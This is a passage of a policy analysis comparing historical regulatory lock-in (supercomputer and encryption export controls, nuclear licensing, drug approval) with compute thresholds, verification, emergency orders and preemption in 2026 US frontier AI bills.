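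Nevada's mistake affected so many cars that the legislature could hardly ignore it, while the makers of MP3 players had no reason to complain about a law that did not cover them. A compute threshold could create the same imbalance, because nobody building a dangerous small model will ask legislators to lower it, while developers of harmless large models will ask for it to be raised.

The article recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, reviewing the rule often, and letting agencies update it quickly. It concedes that agencies often treat required reviews as a formality. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* goes further and argues that replacing each test that stops working with a better one is not enough, and that oversight systems should be able to detect when their own measures are losing accuracy.

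### Supercomputer exports

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of fast computers, which can help design missiles and nuclear weapons. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The table combines dates from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) with Commerce Department notices.

| Date | Level above which exporters needed a license (MTOPS) | Buyers |
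|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1994 | 1,500 | Foreign buyers generally |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Same |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | Civilian and military buyers in those countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Same |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Same |

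From 1992 to 2002 the limit rose almost a thousandfold, doubling about once a year, though the 1992 and 2002 limits applied to different buyers. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1992.

Clustering, or linking many ordinary computers so that they worked as one, was a bigger problem than faster chips. In the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001), an official said that 85,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) equaled 32 Pentium III chips. The Pentagon had determined that relatively unskilled people could easily reach that level by networking computers that were not subject to export controls.

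A study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded by the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. But in November 1997, after reports that American computers had reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute, Congress wrote MTOPS into law. Exporters had to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. The president could raise the threshold but had to justify each increase to Congress and wait before it took effect, at first for six months and later for 60 days.

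By January 2001 the Clinton administration wanted to remove most controls on computer hardware. According to the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), the administration's review had found "no meaningful or effective control measures" for hardware, but the 1997 law required the administration to keep using MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). President Clinton raised the limit and asked Congress to repeal the provisions. In May 2003 the House voted against repeal, 217 to 207.

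The measure eventually changed without a repeal. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new formula. Two months later President Bush wrote to Congress that the level under the 1997 law would now be 0.75 weighted teraflops (Bureau of Industry and Security, *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006*, 2006). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second, and the weighting depends on the type of processor. Clinton's officials had read the same law as requiring a limit in MTOPS. The old measure had therefore lasted partly because of the statute, partly because officials read it cautiously, and partly because there was no agreed replacement.

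Presidents had to justify each change to the threshold, but their justifications were weak. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 over other levels. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export under strict conditions. Under the new threshold, companies could export all but one of them to countries of concern without a license. The Pentagon replied that analyzing every possible military use was impractical. GAO found that presidents had not adequately justified the earlier increases either.

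Presidents continued to work under the 1997 law. President Obama raised the level to 3.0 weighted teraflops, and in 2017 President Trump delegated responsibility for the reports to the Secretary of Commerce. The provision still appears in Title 50 of the U.S. Code with its original level of 2,000 MTOPS, as a note to a section that Congress repealed in 2018.

The commercial damage was probably limited, because officials kept raising the threshold. China bought about 3 percent of American exports of computers and components in 2004, though the controls may have kept that share down. Computer makers lost sales whenever the threshold was too low, so they pressed hard for increases. AI developers would have less reason to fight an outdated threshold that only required them to file reports.

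### Encryption exports

The export limits on encryption failed even though they used an accurate proxy. In the early 1990s, American companies could usually export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Key length was a fairly good measure of how hard a message was to break by trying every key, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

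The limit soon left American exports with weak protection. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, and in 1997 a Berkeley graduate student did it in three and a half hours. The Clinton administration began to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to work on key recovery, a system that would let the government obtain a spare key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

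People found ways around the export controls on encryption. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program, in 1991, and copies spread abroad. Supporters also printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. The *Bernstein* case challenged the licensing rule in court. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries, so the controls were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption from anyone determined to have it. In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed exports of any key length to most private customers after a technical review.

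The old limits lasted longer in software than in law. In 2015 security researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak "export" keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick them into using these keys. Programmers had kept the old options so that new products would work with old ones.

Encryption controls are a better comparison for open-weight restrictions than for training rules. One skilled person can write an encryption program but cannot train a frontier model. Published weights, however, can spread as the encryption program PGP did, and foreign developers already supply substitutes.

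### The copying of 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was far easier to remove than the 1997 computer law. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months after Biden signed it, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived.

| Date | Measure using 10²⁶ | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| February 2024 | California S.B. 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
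| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Never passed |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, for exports of closed weights | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| September 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate |
| September 2025 | California S.B. 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Signed |
| 2026 | Illinois S.B. 315 | Became law |

These drafters probably did not all arrive at the same number independently. Both California bills repeated the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". Copying spared legislators from defending a number of their own and gave developers one definition to follow.

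Under the order, the figure applied only until the Commerce Department issued its own definition, which it had not finished when Trump revoked the order. State legislators therefore made permanent a number that federal officials had expected to revisit. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* had advised that any such threshold come with a way to update it.

When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold, but Kumar and Manning expect dozens to exceed it by the end of 2028. The threshold has not changed in three years, whereas officials raised the supercomputer limit 27-fold between August 1999 and March 2002.

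This shows that definitions spread easily, but it is too early to say that this one is locked in. The EU chose a different figure, and none of the three states has tried and failed to change its own. The first good test may come in 2027, when California has to consider the updates its technology department recommends. If California changes its number, how New York and Illinois respond will show how much harder a definition is to correct once other states have copied it.

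### Nuclear licensing

In 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission issued Part 50, the main American rules for licensing reactors. The rules came to be built around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. A company with another design, such as one cooled by gas or molten salt, had to request exemptions from requirements that made sense only for water-cooled plants. Part 52, a second set of rules issued in 1989, did not solve this problem.

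In 2019 Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor licensing, to write rules for any type of reactor. The Commission's *NRC Unveils First New Reactor Licensing Process in Decades* (2026) announced the result, Part 53, in March 2026, seventy years after Part 50. Applicants could now avoid most of the exemptions they had needed under the old rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes, however, that Part 53 is optional and leaves both older pathways in place. An optional pathway is probably the easiest kind of reform to pass, since companies that have already invested in the old procedure lose nothing.

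President Trump sought faster change through a May 2025 executive order that gave the commission 18 months to rewrite its regulations completely and set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors. The commission proposed a 553-page overhaul the following summer, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported on October 28, less than four weeks before the deadline, that the commission had finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. The change lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration projects.

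The order blamed the commission for the industry's decline. It noted that companies had completed 133 of the reactors authorized between 1954 and 1978, while only two of those authorized since had entered operation. POWER Magazine reports that the order also accused the commission of using hourly fees and long reviews to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development". Hourly billing gives an agency a reason to prolong reviews, but the agency loses that revenue if companies stop applying. Slower growth in electricity demand, high interest rates, cost overruns and the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 also discouraged construction. The need for exemptions is therefore better evidence of lock-in than the number of reactors.

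An AI license could have the same flaw if its rules assumed one long training run followed by one release. A developer that updated its model every week, or built a system from many small models, would need an exemption for each departure from that pattern. Nuclear licensing also shows that postponing revisions is risky, because officials who later rewrite all the rules at once under a deadline may remove useful safety requirements along with obsolete ones.

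### Drug approval

Congress built up American drug regulation after disasters. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. No law required the company to test the product for safety. The Food and Drug Administration could seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which was supposed to contain alcohol. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it after a waiting period unless the agency objected.

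The next major change followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had delayed its American approval because the safety evidence was inadequate. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold, along with "adequate and well-controlled" studies showing that the drug works. Thalidomide's main problem was safety, not effectiveness, but legislatures acting in a crisis tend to pass proposals that already exist. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on a drug bill for years, and the disaster gave it the support it needed.

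*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes reflexive calls for new statutes, rules and agencies whenever a new technology appears. In the drug cases, though, the new laws filled real gaps, and the delay left patients paying for ineffective drugs, in some cases for decades. The FDA had to re-examine more than 3,000 products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962, and it found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

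The stricter system also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the market had fallen by more than half after 1962, though researchers still disagree about how much of the drop the law caused. Later reforms mainly changed procedures and kept the basic requirement to show effectiveness. During the AIDS epidemic, dying patients organized to demand faster access to treatments. In 1992 the FDA created a quicker route for drugs that treat serious diseases, and Congress let it charge companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. A more specific provision from 1962, which mentioned animal tests as part of the evidence needed before human trials, lasted until Congress removed it in 2022.

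Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), warn against simply applying this model to frontier AI. A drug is a fixed substance with a known maker, but an AI product's boundaries are hard to define, several companies may have shaped it, and its possible harms are much less well understood. They recommend learning from lighter forms of regulation and improving the tests first. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to approval regulation but lists steps that governments should take before applying it to frontier models. It notes that by May 2024 the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI, so an old approval system can absorb a new technology that fits its definition of a product.

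### Which rules were hardest to change

The table compares how long officials took to act once a rule's weakness was apparent.

| Rule | Early sign of trouble | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MTOPS limit, from 1999 to 2002 | Ordinary computers kept getting faster | Repeated increases | 3 to 14 months between increases |
| 40-bit encryption limit | A researcher broke a key in 1995 | Mostly lifted in 2000 | Over 4 years |
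| MTOPS as the unit of measurement | Critical study in 1995 | New unit in 2006 | About 10 years |
| Requirements for water-cooled reactors | Companies were building gas-cooled reactors by the 1960s | Optional alternative in 2026 | About 60 years |

Detailed technical requirements inside a licensing system were the hardest to change. Owners of existing plants had already met them, few companies proposed other designs, and the requirements were so long that replacing them took years. A numerical threshold was easy to change when the president or an agency could do it, but its unit of measurement was much harder to change once Congress had written it into a statute.

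Giving an agency the power to revise a rule is therefore useful but not enough to prevent lock-in. Part 50 was an agency regulation, so officials could have rewritten it without waiting for Congress. How specific the rule is seems to matter more. The 1962 requirement for well-controlled studies has lasted because it describes what counts as good evidence for any drug, while Part 50 described a particular kind of machine. An AI license that required convincing evidence of safety would probably stay useful longer than one that listed particular tests, although companies would find it harder to know in advance what would satisfy the official.

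These are only a few well-known cases, and rules that governments changed quietly attract less study. The history is also weak evidence on whether a government should act at all, because a technology can become as hard to change as a rule. In 1925 doctors warned at a federal conference about the danger of adding lead to gasoline, but the government let companies continue. By the time officials began to reduce the lead in the 1970s, refineries and most cars depended on it. Sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles did not end until 1996.

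## How the 2026 US bills combine these rules and allow for revision

In 2026 members of Congress wrote several frontier AI bills that combine compute thresholds, spending tests, outside assessors and powers for officials over releases. The drafters also had to decide how to correct a figure or duty that turned out to be wrong, and their approaches changed a great deal between June and December.

### From one draft to three bills

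Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first major draft, the 269-page Great American AI Act, in June. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support displacing state AI laws, and that Trahan cited the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a reason for joining. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft's frontier provisions required developers to disclose information about their models and obtain a third-party audit, and barred them from punishing whistleblowers. The draft also dealt with jobs, cybersecurity and research. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours of its release.

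On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, described the seven weeks from draft to bill as fast for Congress. Progress then slowed, and Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI kill switch, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of these proposals.

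Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The same month, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act, which they have since released as a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, each of the three current proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

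| Bill | Who is covered | Control over release | Who assesses | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Frontier developers with at least $50 million in revenue | Relies on disclosure and audits | Third-party auditors | Displaced for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for big spenders | Emergency orders | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Displaced on three subjects, with no end date |
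| FRONTIER Act, November | Frontier developers | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding safety standards | Licensed verifiers | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Advanced models | Approval before release | Licensed verifiers | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government safety standards and power to block | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger laws survive |

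### Who checks the largest developers

The July text of the U.S. House bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also write a safety framework, register and hire an auditor every year. A "very large" developer has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. These are totals for the previous 36 months, so a company could reach the $1 billion threshold by spending about $333 million a year, a third of the annual figure that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

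Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government to assess developers' safety measures. The yearly auditor checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, while the IVO judges whether the plan is good enough. The July bill did not require a license for the model itself.

The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain how it will address any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to say whether that response is adequate. If a new capability invalidated an earlier favorable finding, the IVO would have to report it within seven days. This duty would apply only at companies that already have an IVO.

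The IVO, a private firm, would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much like the standard Gary Marcus proposed to the Senate in 2023. The July text set fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that did not hire an IVO, give it access or respond to its findings, but it did not itself require them to carry out the IVO's recommendations.

Critics also doubted that the IVOs would be independent enough. Each company would choose and pay its own IVO, though the department could license only applicants that had shown their independence from the AI industry. Injured people could sue an IVO only for willful misconduct, so losing its license would be the main penalty for careless work. If only two or three IVOs existed, officials might hesitate to close one. Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that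 oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. The July text required companies to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but did not require a running record of decisions.

The system would also have started slowly. The department would have had 180 days to write rules for IVOs, and companies would then have had a year from the first suitable license to hire an IVO. If the department had used all 180 days, the hiring deadline would have fallen at least 18 months after the bill became law.

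### Emergency orders that expire

The July bill's strongest provision let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident had to involve help with a weapon, a serious crime with little human oversight, or a loss of control.

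The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Here is the longest timetable if the company asks for a hearing on the last possible day:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
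| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary could renew a final order for up to another 90 days only by making a new written finding based on the facts at that time. Otherwise, the restriction would end. The July bill thus reversed the usual effect of official delay, since under most licensing systems a company stays barred until it gets a license. This would make an early mistake easier to correct, because the government would have to keep gathering evidence to maintain the order. However, an understaffed department could let a justified order lapse.

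This procedure would have protected Anthropic much better than it was protected in June 2026, when the government's export-control letter led the company to shut down Fable and Mythos. The Secretary would have had to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, show the company all the supporting information at the hearing, and bear the burden of proof. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Fable was offline for 19 days, so the whole shutdown could have ended before a judge could consider the evidence.

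The definitions leave two questions open. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk is enough even if the harm is not close. A Secretary who read this broadly could suspend almost any model with a dangerous ability. The bill is also unclear about marginal risk. It covers weapons help that is "not publicly available", which suggests that a company could defend itself by pointing to a rival's model that gives the same help. Yet the exception for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Anthropic's main argument in June was that other models could do what Fable did, and officials and companies would probably disagree about whether that counts as a defense.

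The bill also made these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue to stop an official who tried to do so another way. This would have somewhat limited informal pressure, but an official could still have cited a different reason. The June letter, for instance, cited the danger of use by foreign military intelligence.

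### A threshold that can only rise

The July bill would require the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary could raise them by regulation but not lower them. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a broader power. It directs the Commission to amend the EU's compute threshold, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold, but the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change.

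Both texts direct officials to consider better algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware is often a reason to raise a threshold, because more companies with harmless models will cross it, but better algorithms are often a reason to lower it, because a dangerous ability then takes less compute. If the compute needed halves every eight months, the same ability would take an eighth as much by the first two-year review. The Under Secretary could not lower the threshold in response without a new act of Congress. The July text doesn't make clear whether the Under Secretary could even reverse an earlier increase.

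One reasonable defense of an increase-only power is that an agency should not be able to extend its own authority to small companies that Congress chose to leave alone. Supporters argued in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that basing coverage on large investments would let smaller companies build new technology instead of dealing with federal red tape. But a legislature could protect small companies in other ways. For example, it could let officials lower the threshold only after published tests had found a dangerous ability in a model below it, and have the lower threshold expire after a year unless officials made a new finding.

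The bill would also have given the Under Secretary little of the information needed for a review. Large developers would have had to register their names, addresses, owners and contacts. Reports on new models would have had to include details such as supported languages, intended uses and risk assessments. Neither the registrations nor the reports would have had to include the amount of compute used to train a model.

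### Preemption and the federal floor

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The June draft would have displaced state rules for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An earlier draft statute, Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), also included a three-year "national learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state laws.

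If Congress does nothing, companies are free of a safety rule once it expires, whereas the expiry of preemption gives states their power back. The companies that benefit from preemption therefore have three years to prepare a campaign for renewal, and they might well succeed. In 1998 Congress barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

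The July FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption but removed the time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing state laws would survive.

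The ban on state rules also covered more models than the federal duties did. It referred to any "AI model", while the duties applied only above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose California discovered that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous and lowered its own threshold to cover them. The federal law would not have covered those models, but it would still have stopped California from making their developers report incidents or submit to audits. Because officials could only raise the federal threshold, only Congress could have closed the gap.

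Suppose, for illustration, that each year Congress has a 10 percent chance of correcting a weak rule and each of three states has a 20 percent chance. If only Congress can act, the chance of a correction within three years is 27 percent. If the states can act too, the chance that at least one of the four makes a correction within three years is about 90 percent, assuming their decisions are independent. A correction in one large state can help people elsewhere, because developers often release the same model across the country. But for the same reason, one state's mistake can burden the whole country, and mistakes are more likely when more legislatures can act.

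That is the best argument for preemption, and the sponsors made a version of it. Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, praised the July bill for "clear, uniform" standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that supporters of the June draft wanted one national baseline for developing frontier models, while leaving most rules about their use to the states. State laws varied little in 2026, however, because only three states had frontier laws and all three used the same compute threshold.

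The three current proposals instead set a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies had asked the Senate for such a floor in September. Congress could set a floor and still avoid fifty different laws by copying its approach to car emissions, which lets California seek permission to set stricter limits than the federal government and lets other states adopt either set of limits.

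A weak federal law can block a stronger one even without preemption, because Congress may regard the matter as settled. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) raised this objection to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had promised to revise the draft.

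### A dangerous model just below the line

A hypothetical company has trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the usual American threshold. The model can attack corporate networks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The company has spent $2 billion on AI in three years, has earned $30 million, and plans to publish the weights next month.

The June draft would have imposed no frontier duties on it, because its revenue is below $50 million. The July FRONTIER Act would have missed it because of the model's compute. The company would not have had to publish a report, and the Secretary could not have issued an emergency order, since those orders apply to frontier models. A richer developer could have published the same model just as freely. The spending tiers apply only to companies that have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, and even their safety frameworks have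 to cover only models above that line. States, meanwhile, could not have required an audit. (The EU's lower threshold would cover the model.)

A little more training would change the result. The July bill counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would put the model over the threshold. That would cost about $8 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices. The Secretary could then stop the release, but might not hear about it in time, because the bill let a developer publish its report at the same time as the model, and this company is too small to need an IVO that could warn the government earlier.

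An order would do little once a model's weights are public. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and acted with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone. It would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. The July bill listed the release of a model's weights as an example of a change that could require a new risk assessment and report, but it did not require the developer to wait for anyone to read the report.

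Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in the three current bills, not their definitions of a covered model or any special rules for open weights. For this company the definition matters most:

| Bill | If coverage starts at 10²⁶ operations | If coverage starts at a tested level of cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, November | May publish | May publish unless the government blocks the model |
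| MONITOR Act | May publish | May publish only with approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | May publish | For most of the first 18 months, may publish unless an emergency order stops it; after that, only if the model meets the standards |

Under any of the three, a state could fill the gap with its own law. The MONITOR Act would most reliably prevent publication if it covered the model, because the company would have to wait for an answer. The other emergency powers depend on an official noticing the danger first.

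### Approval, evaluators and limits on growth

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. It therefore faces the usual objections to licensing. The effect of a licensing rule also depends heavily on what happens when officials miss a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology made this point about a different framework, in which a developer could release its model if government testers did not finish in time. Having too few testers would weaken that requirement. If the law instead made the developer keep waiting, a staff shortage would block the release.

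Schiff (2026) gave reasons for legislation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* before announcing the bill. Schiff argued that Congress had failed on social media by letting companies regulate themselves, and wanted the law to require truly independent monitors inside every AI company. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it supports mandatory inspection more directly than it does licensing.

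Civil-society groups objected to earlier proposals because companies would still set many of their own safety rules. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for binding standards written by the government. The revised FRONTIER Act does not include such standards, but the SAFE draft does. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs defended this by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". The evaluators would see problems earlier than an outside auditor who visits twice a year, but working beside a company's staff every day may also lead them to share its views.

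The SAFE draft is also the first of these bills to address the speed of AI development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow or on the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

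A limit on resources would be easier to check than one on capabilities, but it would control less. Suppose CAISI let a company double its training compute each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by two-thirds. The company could then progress as much each year as if its compute had grown sixfold. A limit on capabilities would avoid this problem, but a company may not know that a model has exceeded it until after training. Either limit would apply only to companies within reach of American law, so a foreign competitor could exceed it.

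The SAFE draft's most serious weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Open models have recently lagged the frontier by four to seven months in cyber ability, so at that pace the delay is more than twice as long as they would need to reach today's frontier. The emergency power would help because it would be available almost immediately, but without standards, officials would have to decide case by case what is too dangerous. A shorter first stage could require companies to report training compute and test results within 60 days, while officials write the harder rules. Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and wanted Congress to act swiftly but "get it right".

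The sponsors will probably have another chance to revise all three proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its supporters would have to introduce it again.
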